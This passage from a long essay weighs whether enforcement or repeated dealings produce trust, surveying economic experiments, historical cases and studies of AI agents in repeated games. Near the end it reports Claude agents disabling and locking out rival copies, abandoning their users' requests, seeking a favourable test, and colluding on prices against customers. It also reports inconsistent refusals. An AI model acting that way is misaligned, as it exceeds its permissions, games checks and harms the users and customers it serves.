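Advising companies to abandon their contracts would be hasty. Imbert's *Contractual Effects on Trust in Interorganizational Relationships* finds many uncertainties in the research on real firms, and notes that recent work looks at what a contract contains as well as whether one exists. A contract that says when the cart is due and what counts as a sound wheel can prevent quarrels between two honest people, whatever penalties it includes.

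Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner compared the effects of talking and fines in "Covenants with and without a Sword", a 1992 paper whose title is a reply to Hobbes. Their participants drew on a shared resource that yielded less for everyone if they overused it. Some groups could talk, some could pay to fine one another, and some could do both. Talking raised earnings even when nobody could enforce the agreements. Fines without talking helped much less, because people spent so much on them. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines earned about 90 per cent of the possible maximum, after paying the system's costs.

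People may learn something different from a fine they have agreed on than from one an experimenter imposes. When the miller sees her neighbours vote to punish cheats, she learns that they want everyone to keep agreements, so the vote can raise her trust in them as well as her confidence in the fine. But the groups that chose fines may have been unusually cooperative before they voted. The idea that voting raises trust also goes beyond the data from Ostrom and her colleagues, who measured what people earned and how well they kept their agreements, not how much they trusted each other.

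### Does punishment need trust in order to work?

In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported results from the punishment game in 16 cities around the world. Punishment raised contributions by 2.14 standard deviations in their Australian sample but had no clear effect in the Greek and Saudi ones. In some places, people often punished those who gave more than they did, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. Herrmann and colleagues found more of this antisocial punishment in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

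Balliet and Van Lange asked whether trust could explain such differences. On one view, punishment should work best where trust is low, because people there expect others to cooperate only under threat. On the other, it should work best where trust is high, because people there can count on one another to punish free riders, who then feel guilty and don't retaliate. To test these views, they combined 83 results from 7,361 people in 18 societies with national surveys asking whether most people can be trusted.

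On average, punishment raised contributions by 0.77 standard deviations, or 0.57 after an adjustment for studies that may have gone unpublished because they found no effect. The effect was larger in societies with more trust, even when Balliet and Van Lange controlled for features of the experiments and for national differences such as wealth and democracy.

If punishment can work only where trust already exists, Hobbes was wrong to put punishment before trust. But trust alone accounted for only 11 per cent of the variation in the results, and several countries don't fit the pattern.

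| Country | Trust index | Effect of punishment, in standard deviations | Results combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 166 | 1.12 | 1 |
| Saudi Arabia | 107 | −0.15 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 106 | 1.76 | 6 |
| Australia | 94 | 2.14 | 1 |
| United States | 59 | 0.81 | 15 |
| Russia | 57 | 0.03 | 7 |
| Israel | 50 | 1.03 | 4 |
| Turkey | 9 | 0.33 | 1 |

Twelve of the 18 countries contributed only one result each. If we weight every country equally, the correlation between trust and the effect of punishment is about 0.41, and with so few countries, chance could plausibly explain it. Results also varied widely within countries, from −0.09 to 4.51 in the Netherlands. Six of the seven Russian results came from one-round games, in which punishment has little time to change anyone's behaviour. The seventh came from a ten-round game and showed an effect of 0.39. Balliet and Van Lange adjusted for the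 number of rounds, but such differences make any single country's average unreliable. They also acknowledge that the participants were students, and that people in different cultures may think of different groups when a survey asks about "most people".

Even if the pattern is real, a follower of Hobbes could reasonably reply that reliable courts may lead people both to trust strangers and to accept punishment as fair. Balliet and Van Lange controlled for democracy and wealth but not specifically for the rule of law, which Herrmann and colleagues had linked to antisocial punishment. Balliet and Van Lange doubt that the influence runs in only one direction and suggest that trust and enforcement strengthen each other.

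Societies may also differ in how they usually enforce cooperation. In *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement* (2026), Otto studied 128 preindustrial societies and 272 present-day regions and found that people rely more on revenge where they hold strong beliefs about honour, and more on reputation where their moral rules cover mainly their own group. Anonymous players in a laboratory can't damage anyone's reputation, and people who think honour requires revenge may retaliate when someone fines them. The punishment game may therefore suit some societies better than others for reasons that have little to do with how much people trust strangers.

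Experiments that compare people within one place avoid some of these difficulties. In *When sanctions fail to increase cooperation in social dilemmas*, Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006) gave people an alternative way to defect. Among those who didn't expect others to cooperate, the sanction left the group worse off. In the Zurich labour markets described earlier, experimenters varied employers' trust directly. This provides firmer evidence that enforcement can depend on trust in the partner than a comparison of countries does, but the employers had to do the enforcing themselves.

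An authority that punishes every cheat can secure cooperation even among people who don't trust each other. Balliet and Van Lange included only punishment by fellow players, so their results don't show how well a central enforcer works in a distrustful society. Van Lange and colleagues mention tentative evidence that punishment by fellow members works better than punishment by an authority. According to Mulder, van Dijk and De Cremer's *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations* (2006), the harm a sanction does also depends on how much people trust the authority behind it.

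Guala (2010) accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in the laboratory but doubts that it does so elsewhere. He argues that neither ethnographic evidence nor the history of shared resources supports the idea that people commonly sustain cooperation by punishing one another at their own expense. In his view, the institutions people develop for themselves usually keep the burden of imposing sanctions low and turn short encounters into open-ended relationships.

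## How have people cooperated without a state, and what do surveys add?

If Guala is right that punishment works differently outside the laboratory, the best evidence should come from real groups that cooperated for decades with little help from a state. Researchers have focused on three: a network of medieval merchants, communities that share fisheries and pastures, and the Sicilian mafia. The mafia differs from the other two because it is itself an enforcer.

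### Merchants who shared news of cheats

In the eleventh century, Jewish merchants from North Africa and Sicily, known as the Maghribi traders, shipped goods across the Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, could save himself a voyage by having a trader in Palermo sell his goods there. But the Palermo agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Historians know about these dealings from papers in the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom for discarded writings in a Fustat synagogue.

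The economic historian Avner Greif argued from 1989 onwards that the Maghribi traders kept their agents honest through what he called a coalition. They mostly hired one another, passed on news of misconduct in their letters, and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a fellow member. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, defends this account and explains why a merchant would boycott an agent who had never harmed him. The merchant will refuse to hire the cheat if he expects other merchants to refuse too, even if he feels no loyalty to the victim and doesn't think the cheat has a worse character than other agents.

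A simplified version of Greif's model shows why. Suppose an agent can steal goods worth 15 points, after which nobody will hire him again. If δ is 0.8 and an agent with a clean record always finds work, a wage of 3 points a voyage keeps him honest, because 3/(1 − 0.8) is 15. Now suppose the merchant and agent have a one-in-four chance of having to part after each voyage, perhaps because trade routes have changed. A known cheat doesn't find another merchant, so his effective δ is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. He needs a wage of 6 to stay honest, since 6/(1 − 0.6) is 15. Merchants avoid him because he costs twice as much as an agent with a clean record. If they expected only his victim to react, he would cost the same as other agents and they would have no reason to avoid him.

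Greif finds signs of such boycotts in the letters. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money, complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody would go into business with him. After a merchant in Fustat accused Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, his agent in Tunisia, of keeping the proceeds of a sale, people who owed Yaḥyā money stopped paying him. An agent who also traded on his own account therefore had more to lose by cheating. Greif found that 71 per cent of the Maghribi traders worked as both merchants and agents, compared with 21 per cent in Genoa in the mid-twelfth century.

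Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, denied that the coalition had ever existed. They pointed out that the traders often drew up formal partnerships and could take disputes to Jewish courts or to the Muslim authorities, who sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. In the version they published in 2012, they accepted that some traders belonged to a web of trusted associates, but said that it was neither exclusive nor clearly defined, and that traders used it together with the law.

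Greif replies that he never denied that the traders used courts. He asks whether a court could deter an agent overseas. He counts at most four disputes over agents in all the works his critics cite, and in a collection of 745 documents he finds no more than six court papers that could have come from such disputes. One merchant waited about ten years to sue a partner who had been avoiding him, and did so only after hearing that the man was in Fustat. Courts also awarded no damages and charged no interest on late payments, so an agent could profit from delay. But Greif grants that courts made misconduct public and helped define what counted as cheating.

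The number of lawsuits can't settle the dispute because, as Greif himself points out, lawsuits are rare both when courts deter cheating very well and when they are useless. Boycotts raise the same difficulty. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, quotes the historian Jessica Goldberg's objection that there is no evidence that the community ever excluded a full merchant. But exclusion would also have been rare if traders feared it enough. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, still argues that the community used reputation as a group to enforce agreements, though not in the way Greif proposed.

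Bernstein studied about 200 of the letters and suggests that reputation could have worked without a closed coalition. Traders in each port knew one another well, and fewer ties connected the ports. News of a cheat could therefore reach distant merchants in a few steps, even though nobody kept everyone informed. Bernstein offers this as a possible explanation, and it fits the evidence on both sides better than a closed coalition does.

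Fellow traders could therefore observe at least some of the cheating, and anyone who might have hired the cheat, or who owed him money, could punish him. Whether trust came first is less clear. Many of the traders had home towns and relatives in common before they did business together, and Greif says that their information network grew out of their migration to Tunisia. But the letters date from when the trade was already running, so they don't record how the first merchants came to rely on one another. The traders also lived in a society with courts and governments, even if these could do little about a distant agent. The judge in the law merchant model also relied on reputation, but the Maghribis had no single record-keeper who could refuse to clear a debtor.

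A group that depends on gossip among its members may have trouble trading with outsiders. Other members won't hire an outsider anyway, so he has less reason to protect his reputation among them. In Greif's sample, only 2 per cent of the Maghribis' agents were Muslims, although Jews and Muslims often did other kinds of business together. In Genoa, where Greif thinks merchants relied more on courts, non-Genoese sent or carried at least 18 per cent of the value that went abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. The comparison is only suggestive, because the first figure is a share of agents and the second is a share of value.

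### Commons that users police themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found a different arrangement among people who share a fishery, a pasture or an irrigation canal. Each user gains by taking more, but if they all do, they deplete the resource. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom describes how fishers at Alanya in Turkey came to blows over the best fishing spots in the early 1970s. Over about a decade, they worked out a rota. Every September they drew lots for named spots, and each boat then moved along one spot a day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones.

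The rota made cheating easy to detect. A fisher who took someone else's spot would meet its rightful user there that morning, and the other fishers had good reason to support the victim because they would want the same protection on their own turn. Nobody had to pay for a patrol. In the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 limited how many cows each household could graze on the high pasture, a local official fined offenders and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for them.

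Users of long-lived commons usually punish a first offence lightly and increase the penalty if the offender persists, a practice Ostrom called graduated sanctions. Small fines seem too weak by Hobbes's rule, since an extra cow on the pasture may be worth more than the fine. Ostrom explained that most users are willing to keep the rules as long as the others do. A small fine reminds the offender that people are watching and reassures everyone else that they aren't the only ones complying.

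In the assurance game used earlier, a user should cooperate if she is more than two-thirds sure that the others will. If the guard reports that nine out of ten households kept to their limit, she has enough confidence to keep to hers, even without the threat of a fine. Monitoring raises p, her confidence in the others, whereas Hobbes's punishment changes what she would gain by cheating. But monitoring alone won't restrain a user who prefers to cheat whatever the others do, so the heavier penalties still matter.

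These communities don't fully support either account. They have monitors and fines, as Hobbes thought necessary, but the people who follow the rules also make them and largely enforce them. The users expect to go on living beside one another, as Hume's farmers did, but they don't rely on that alone. The fishers at Alanya can't have trusted one another much when they began, since they were fighting. But they shared a town and a livelihood, and each could see that the fighting was hurting them all.

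The Alanya fishers also involved the state, giving their list of spots to the mayor and the local police each year, and Ostrom's conditions for lasting success include a government that at least recognises people's right to organise. She chose many of her cases because they had lasted, so they don't show how often such attempts fail, although she described some failures too. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found that the evidence supported her conditions well. Her cases also support Guala's claim about what people give up to enforce rules, since the fishers and the Swiss official could enforce theirs with little sacrifice, unlike many participants in her laboratory experiments.

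### An enforcer who profits from distrust

In *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993), Gambetta argues that the mafia's main business is selling protection to people who can't rely on each other or on the state. He quotes a cattle breeder who expected every butcher to cheat him and knew the butchers expected the same of him. They could still do business if both paid a third man, Peppe, a share of the price to guarantee the deal.

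Peppe does what Hobbes asked of an enforcer by making the breeder and the butcher afraid to break their agreement. But he earns his living from their distrust, and Kreps's trust game shows how much he could lose if they came to trust each other. Suppose Peppe offers to guarantee that the carpenter will deliver, which would bring the miller 10 points before Peppe's fee. Without him, she can expect 15p − 5 points from trusting the carpenter, where p is the probability that the carpenter is honest, or 0 if she stays at home. If she puts p at one-third or less, she would pay Peppe up to 10 points. At 80 per cent she would pay at most 3, and if she were certain of the carpenter she would pay nothing.

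Gambetta concludes that a mafioso has an interest in preserving some distrust. If he protected every buyer against every fraud, sellers would give up cheating because it never worked, and buyers would stop paying for protection. He does better by protecting only his customers. Their deals then go through, but neither side learns that the other is honest, and anyone without protection still has good reason to be afraid.

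Mafiosi don't trust each other. Farrell writes in *The Political Economy of Trust* that a mafioso has to work out whether an apparent friend means to lure him somewhere quiet and strangle him. Farrell argues that people can use the same ways of passing on information and forming expectations to build trust in one setting and distrust in another. A trader who hears many stories of honest dealing expects the next partner to be honest, while a mafioso who hears many stories of betrayal expects the next partner to betray him.

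The mafia is a serious problem for the claim that any sufficiently strong enforcer makes trust rational. Hobbes has two replies. First, the mafia consists of rival groups, none of which can suppress the others, so Sicilians who paid for protection had many enforcers and no sovereign. Second, he says in chapter 30 of *Leviathan* that the sovereign must administer justice equally to rich and poor. This adds a condition to his argument about covenants, because fear of an unfair enforcer can also make people keep their agreements. If the enforcer must be fair before people can trust strangers, his power alone isn't enough.

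Mafia protection, like the merchants' boycott, raises a question about history. Gambetta traces the mafia to nineteenth-century Sicily, where private property was spreading and the new Italian state had little credible authority. Widespread distrust created demand for protection, and the protectors then helped preserve that distrust. Someone who studied Sicily a century later would find weak courts, private violence and low trust together, and could not tell from that alone which had come first.

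### Do clubs or courts produce trust in strangers?

Researchers who compare whole societies usually measure generalised trust by asking survey respondents whether most people can be trusted or whether you need to be very careful in dealing with them. In recent rounds of the World Values Survey, more than 60 per cent of people in Norway and Sweden said that most people can be trusted, compared with fewer than 10 per cent in Colombia, Brazil and Peru.

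The political scientist Robert Putnam tried to explain such differences within Italy, which set up regional governments in 1970 with much the same formal powers. He and his colleagues followed them for two decades. *Making Democracy Work* (1993) reported that the regions with the most civic life had the best governments. Putnam measured civic life by membership of sports clubs and other associations, newspaper reading and voting habits, and its correlation with government performance was 0.92. He argued that people who sing in a choir or play in a football team together learn to cooperate, and that the trust they develop extends to other people and makes government work better.

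Putnam traced the pattern to the Middle Ages, when northern cities governed themselves and a powerful Norman monarchy ruled the south. If he is right, this is a problem for Hobbes's account, because the region with the strongest ruler ended up with the least trust. But so much happened in the following eight centuries that the difference between north and south could have many causes. In 2016, Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales made a more careful comparison, between cities that had been self-governing in the Middle Ages and similar cities nearby that had not. The formerly independent cities still had more of what they call civic capital, and the effect was larger where independence had lasted longer. This makes a medieval influence more believable, but it doesn't show that associations produced the civic capital, because self-governing cities also had their own courts and officials.

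Farrell objects that Putnam doesn't explain how trust arises. Putnam wrote that people develop norms of reciprocity because these make cooperation easier, but a practice doesn't arise just because it would benefit everyone. Hume's neighbours would both have gained by helping each other, yet they lost their harvests. Farrell also doubts that the survey question measures much of what matters, because people usually trust a particular person with particular things. Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel found in 2011 that people in some countries take "most people" to mean a much narrower circle than people elsewhere do, so differences between countries partly reflect how people understand the phrase.

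Members of associations tend to be more trusting, but trusting people may simply be more likely to join. Erik van Ingen and René Bekkers tested this in 2015 with surveys from five countries that questioned the same people repeatedly. When people joined or left associations, their trust hardly changed. This counts heavily against the claim that membership makes adults more trusting, though people who grow up in a town full of associations might benefit without joining one.

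Bo Rothstein and Dietlind Stolle argue that trust in strangers comes mainly from fair and effective public institutions, especially the police, the courts and the offices that hand out benefits. Someone who sees officials taking bribes learns that they are dishonest, may infer that other people get ahead by bribing them, and may have to pay bribes herself. If officials treat everyone alike, she has less reason to think that strangers got what they have by cheating. Like Hobbes's account, this one puts institutions before trust, but it depends on how officials behave as well as on their power to punish. It also explains how Sicily could have plenty of enforcement and little generalised trust.

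Farrell takes a position between these views. He compares makers of packaging machines in Emilia-Romagna in Italy with makers of machine tools in Baden-Württemberg in Germany. Both regions are known for small firms that cooperate unusually closely, but their institutions differ. He argues that institutions shape what a firm expects of others, and so influence but do not fully determine whom it can trust. Like James, he thinks there would be little need for trust if incentives fully determined how people behave. He criticizes scholars on his own side of the debate on these grounds, because they often treat trust as nothing more than confidence in institutions.

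### Migrants, repeated surveys and old borders

A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations, because countries with honest courts also tend to have trusting people. Studying migrants helps, since they bring their upbringing but come under new institutions. In a 2013 study of immigrants in western Europe, Peter Thisted Dinesen found that they were more trusting if people in their country of origin were trusting, and also if the institutions of their new country were less corrupt. Uslaner found in 2008 that an inherited difference can last for generations, since Americans whose grandparents came from high-trust countries tended to be more trusting themselves.

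This is better evidence than a comparison of countries, but people don't migrate at random. Those who move to Denmark may be unusually ready to trust. Once there, they meet trusting neighbours as well as honest officials, so their trust may rise because of how the neighbours treat them.

Surveys that return to the same people can show which attitude changes first. Kim Mannemar Sønderskov and Dinesen (2016) used two such surveys from Denmark and found strong evidence that trust in public institutions increased people's trust in one another, but little evidence of an effect in the other direction. An experiment by Andrea Martinangeli, Rothstein and colleagues (2024) supports the same conclusion more directly. They put participants under better or worse institutions, then measured their trust in a separate setting. Those who had experienced better institutions trusted more. But the Danes already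 lived in a society with high trust and reliable courts, and the experiment's institutions lasted only as long as the session.

National trends also make it hard to believe that medieval history fixes a country's level of trust. The share of Danes who said that most people can be trusted rose from 47 per cent in 1979 to 79 per cent in 2009. In the United States, it fell from 46 per cent in 1972 to 34 per cent in 2018. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that its latest survey had again found 34 per cent. American courts kept enforcing contracts throughout, so trust in strangers must depend on more than contract enforcement.

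Economic historians look for past events that changed people's trust or institutions for reasons unrelated to how trusting those people already were. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon (2011) combined records of the slave trade with a survey of about 20,000 people in 17 African countries. People whose ancestors belonged to heavily raided ethnic groups trusted others less, including their relatives and neighbours. Raiders had often worked with people their victims knew, so distrust would have been sensible at the time. Nunn and Wantchekon estimate that most of the effect persists through beliefs and values, and less through the quality of local institutions. Trust can therefore outlast the conditions that shaped it, but this doesn't mean that people in the region lacked institutions before the raids.

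A study of the old Habsburg border distinguishes trust in enforcers from trust in other people. In 2016, Sascha Becker and colleagues compared people on either side of the border, which once divided eastern European communities that have now shared the same national institutions for about a century. People on the Habsburg side, where the empire's officials had been well respected, trusted the courts and police more and reported less bribery, but they were not clearly more trusting of other people. An honest administration may give people lasting confidence in courts and police without making them more willing to rely on strangers.

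Strong institutions may even weaken the habits that make people trustworthy. The Kuba Kingdom, which arose in the early seventeenth century in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, had courts, juries and a police force, while its neighbours lived in smaller chiefdoms and independent villages. Sara Lowes and colleagues reported in 2017 that descendants of the kingdom's people were more likely than descendants of its neighbours to break rules and cheat for money in experiments. They suggest that parents put less effort into teaching children to follow rules when courts punish rule-breaking, and Kuba parents said that such teaching was less important. Rothstein and Stolle would predict the reverse, though the Kuba courts served a king, and the experiments took place after a period of colonial rule.

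## Do AI agents come to cooperate through repeated dealings?

Everyone in the experiments and surveys described so far grew up with both laws and repeated dealings, so it is hard to tell which taught them to trust. Researchers can control the whole history of a computer program that starts untrained. They can have two such programs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no enforcer and see whether the programs start to cooperate.

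Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a less clear test of whether repeated dealings produce cooperation. Developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing, including books about trust, contracts and tit for tat. An LLM agent, a program in which such a model chooses the actions, therefore starts its first game with a great deal of information about cooperation.

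### Why learning programs tend to defect

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring higher rewards. Suppose two such programs play the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, and each begins by cooperating at random half the time. Against a random partner, defecting earns 3.5 points a round on average and cooperating earns 2, so both programs learn to defect. Once both defect, a program that tries cooperating again gets 0 points instead of 2, and soon stops.

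Either program could have escaped this by learning to play tit for tat, which would have taught the other that defecting loses future cooperation. But returning cooperation is worthwhile only with a partner that responds to it, and at the start neither program responds to the other's moves.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives two general reasons for the failure. A repeated game has many equilibria, and programs that each pursue their own reward often settle on a bad one. Each program also treats its partner as a fixed part of its surroundings, so it doesn't account for how its own moves affect what the partner learns.

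### Learning to influence a partner

For several years, researchers have been building programs that take into account that their partner is also learning. Some calculate how their own moves will change what the partner learns. This calculation requires the partner's learning rule, and it becomes inconsistent if the partner is making the same calculation. Other programs change their strategy slowly while the partner learns quickly, so they can adjust to the effects of their behaviour over many of the partner's adjustments. These can learn to cooperate, but only if someone decides in advance which programs are slow and which are fast.

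Alexander Meulemans and colleagues explained in 2025 why such programs end up cooperating. Their explanation starts with extortion, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. Suppose an extortioner always defects after its partner defects, and cooperates 60 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates. The partner gets 2 points a round if it always defects and 2.4 if it always cooperates. A partner that learns from its rewards will therefore learn to cooperate, and the extortioner will then get 4.4 points a round.

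Two extortioners that stuck to this rule would soon be defecting against each other. But if both are still learning, each can gain more by rewarding the other's cooperation, and each responds to the other's rewards by cooperating more.

Weis and colleagues found that programs can learn all this without a division into fast and slow learners. Their programs played 100-round matches, half of them against another learner and half against a randomly generated simple program. Each simple program had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The learners weren't told which kind of partner they had, so they had to work it out from the partner's moves. The learners came to cooperate with each other under two different learning methods.

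Weis and colleagues then tested each step of the explanation separately. A learner trained only against the simple programs quickly found the best reply to whichever one it met. A second learner, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it. When two extortioners trained together, they became more cooperative both within matches and from one match to the next.

Cooperation collapsed into mutual defection when learners trained without the simple programs and met only other learners. It also collapsed when learners were given their partner's identity at the start of each match, along with its strategy if it was a simple program. A learner that already has its partner's strategy doesn't have to learn from the partner's moves during the match, so the partner can't influence it by rewarding cooperation. The effect of identifying partners is surprising, because people cooperate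 more easily when they can recognise theirs.

These experiments partly support Hume, in that programs with no enforcer, goodwill or upbringing learned to cooperate because it got them more from their partners. But every version used 100-round matches, and some still ended in mutual defection. Repetition made cooperation possible, but the learners also needed experience with many kinds of partner.

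### Language models in repeated games

LLM agents usually don't learn this way while they play. The model stays the same, and the agent adapts only because each new prompt (the text the model responds to) includes the moves so far.

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), an early study, had OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 10-round games against each other and against simple programs. One program defected in the first round of a prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in all the rest. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after that defection. It still defected in every round when the prompt explained exactly what the program would do. But when the prompt said that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again in the third round.

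GPT-4's unforgiving play was reasonable given the prompt, which described a game of known length. In such a game, a player whose partner is certain to cooperate regardless gets the most points by defecting. GPT-4 had more trouble with a game in which two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones, like the miller and the carpenter choosing a ruler. It couldn't match a partner who alternated between the two options. The published version, *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), adds games against people and reports that GPT-4 coordinated better when it had to predict the other player's move first.

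In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for 1,000-round matches. When asked for cooperative or neutral strategies, both models mostly wrote ones that began by cooperating and then roughly followed tit for tat. GPT-4o's neutral strategies cooperated with each other in 99 per cent of rounds, compared with 30 per cent for its aggressive strategies.

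Errors damaged this cooperation, as they had in Axelrod's tournament. Willis and colleagues reversed each move with 10 per cent probability. With Axelrod's payoffs, two players who always try to cooperate would average 2.89 points a round despite these errors. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 2.62 against each other, and Claude's averaged 2.07.

Willis and colleagues also ran simulations in which successful strategies replaced unsuccessful ones. When a population began with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral players, aggressive players took over in 14 per cent of runs with GPT-4o and 4 per cent with Claude. When two thirds of the players began as aggressive, the figures rose to 66 and 36 per cent. As with the employers in Zurich, the result depended heavily on the starting conditions.

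### Changing the chance of another round

Neither of these studies varied the continuation probability δ, on which the repeated-interaction account depends most. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied it in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, using tournaments with 24 players, most of them classic programs such as tit for tat. They used Axelrod's payoffs, for which cooperation needs a δ of at least 1/2. Each prompt gave the rules, the moves so far and the chance that the match would end after each round. No match lasted more than 30 rounds.

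The table shows how often two of the models cooperated. The trust thresholds are calculated as before, assuming that each player either always defects or cooperates until the other defects. The calculation does not account for the 30-round limit.

| Chance that a round is the last | δ | Trust threshold | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 6% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 20% | 77% | 87% |
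| 75% | 0.25 | No confidence is enough | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini behaved much as the repeated-interaction account predicts. It cooperated when matches were expected to last long enough to make cooperation worthwhile, and almost stopped when they weren't. GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the tournament where it had the least reason to, and was eliminated after two of the five phases. Three in four matches in that tournament ended after a single round, so the cooperation rate mainly reflects models' first moves. GPT-4o mini cooperated on its first move whatever the prompt said about how long the match might last.

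In a final tournament with a 10 per cent chance of ending, Payne and Alloui-Cros entered these two models and Claude 3 Haiku alongside only two kinds of conventional program. Each of the three models cooperated in more than 92 per cent of its moves. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so small differences between the rates may be due to chance.

Other comparisons suggest that repetition affects some models more than others. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), agents acted as users, AI developers and regulators. GPT-4o's choices changed more than Mistral Large's when the game lasted 10 rounds instead of one. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large reduced their penalties over the rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a sign of growing cooperation.

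Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied reputation in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* using the donor game, in which one player gives something up to benefit another and may later receive help from somebody else. After each of 10 generations, the more successful half of the agents survived and advised new agents, which then wrote their own strategies. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over the generations, those based on GPT-4o became less cooperative, and those based on Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable increase. Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule out that new strategies drifted in one direction whether or not they succeeded. A comparison group in which success didn't affect survival would have tested this.

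Developers have since replaced these models, but *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation still differs between companies' models and between generations of models. A result for one model is therefore a poor guide to how much the next one will cooperate.

### Have the models learned to cooperate or read about it?

When two LLM agents cooperate in a repeated game, they may be responding to each other or reproducing text about such games from their training data. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorized text could not have helped the models much, because nobody had published results for tournaments like theirs. They also collected nearly 32,000 of the models' explanations for their moves, many of which discussed how long the match might last or what strategy the opponent was following.

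This shows that the models weren't copying a known result, but they could still have been applying a rule from their training data. Textbooks explain that cooperation depends on the chance of another round, and the prompts included that chance alongside the best-known payoffs in the field. Willis and colleagues tried to disguise the game with stories, such as a trade negotiation, and the models still wrote strategies from game theory. But Gemini and GPT-4o mini were presumably trained on many of the same books, so those books alone can't explain why the two played so differently when games were likely to be short.

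Small changes to a prompt can also alter play. When Willis and colleagues described the game as a story, Claude's cooperative strategies were more robust to errors, averaging 2.51 points instead of 2.07. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academic scientists sharing their findings, but agreed when the characters were commercial engineers. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, some GPT-4o players cooperated more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin. The Centre for Human Progress's *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) cites a test in which four recent models changed up to 22 per cent of their moral judgements when the considerations were reordered.

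People are sensitive to wording too. But the language of the instructions doesn't change how likely another round is or what the partner has done. If an agent cooperates more or less often when the language changes, it must be responding to something besides its dealings with that partner.

### Groups of Claude agents

Agents in a prisoner's dilemma choose between two moves, while agents at work must decide what to do, tell others about it and combine the results. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of Claude agents did this kind of work. Anthropic found that agents work well together when one can treat another as a tool, sending it a clear request and getting an answer. They have more trouble treating another agent as a lasting peer with its own goals.

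In one experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. Agents based on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, often changed the same files in conflicting ways and then abandoned the work. In the largest groups, the Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but they merged few of them into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided such conflicts by each working mostly in their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes. Putting one agent in charge of the others made little difference.

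These agents all wanted the same result, so none of them was tempted to exploit the others. They failed for lack of skill, a problem neither Hobbes nor Hume had in mind. Such failures are common in other tests too. In *CooperBench* (2026), pairs of coding agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at only 25 per cent of their joint tasks. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from three companies on everyday tasks such as group food orders. The group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Researchers can therefore learn little about trust from the cooperation rate on such a task unless they also know whether the agents were able to cooperate.

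Anthropic also gave agents conflicting goals. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. They shut down each other's processes, disguised their own and locked each other out. Hobbes predicted this sequence, in which competition leads to distrust and distrust to striking first.

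But most runs with Mythos 5 didn't end the way Hobbes described. The agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of 120 runs, sometimes after one had locked the others out. Runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly ended by force or never settled. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which version of the program performed best, and the losers gave up their claims although nobody could have forced them to. They also abandoned what their users had asked for, and the agent that favoured the winning language had looked for a test that would suit it. The agents had four hours together whichever model they ran on, so the length of their dealings can't explain why some made peace and others didn't.

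Agents cooperated most easily where it harmed outsiders, as when sellers coordinated prices at their customers' expense. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any way to communicate directly, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. The repeated-interaction account explains this, since each seller could see a price cut and respond in the next round.

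### When the partner is a copy

Many of these agents were copies of a single model, which gives them another possible reason to cooperate. Suppose an agent in a single prisoner's dilemma believes that its partner will make the same choice with probability m, because both reason the same way. It expects 4m points from cooperating and 2m + 5(1 − m), or 5 − 3m, from defecting. Cooperating looks better when m is above 5/7, about 71 per cent, even if the two will never meet again.

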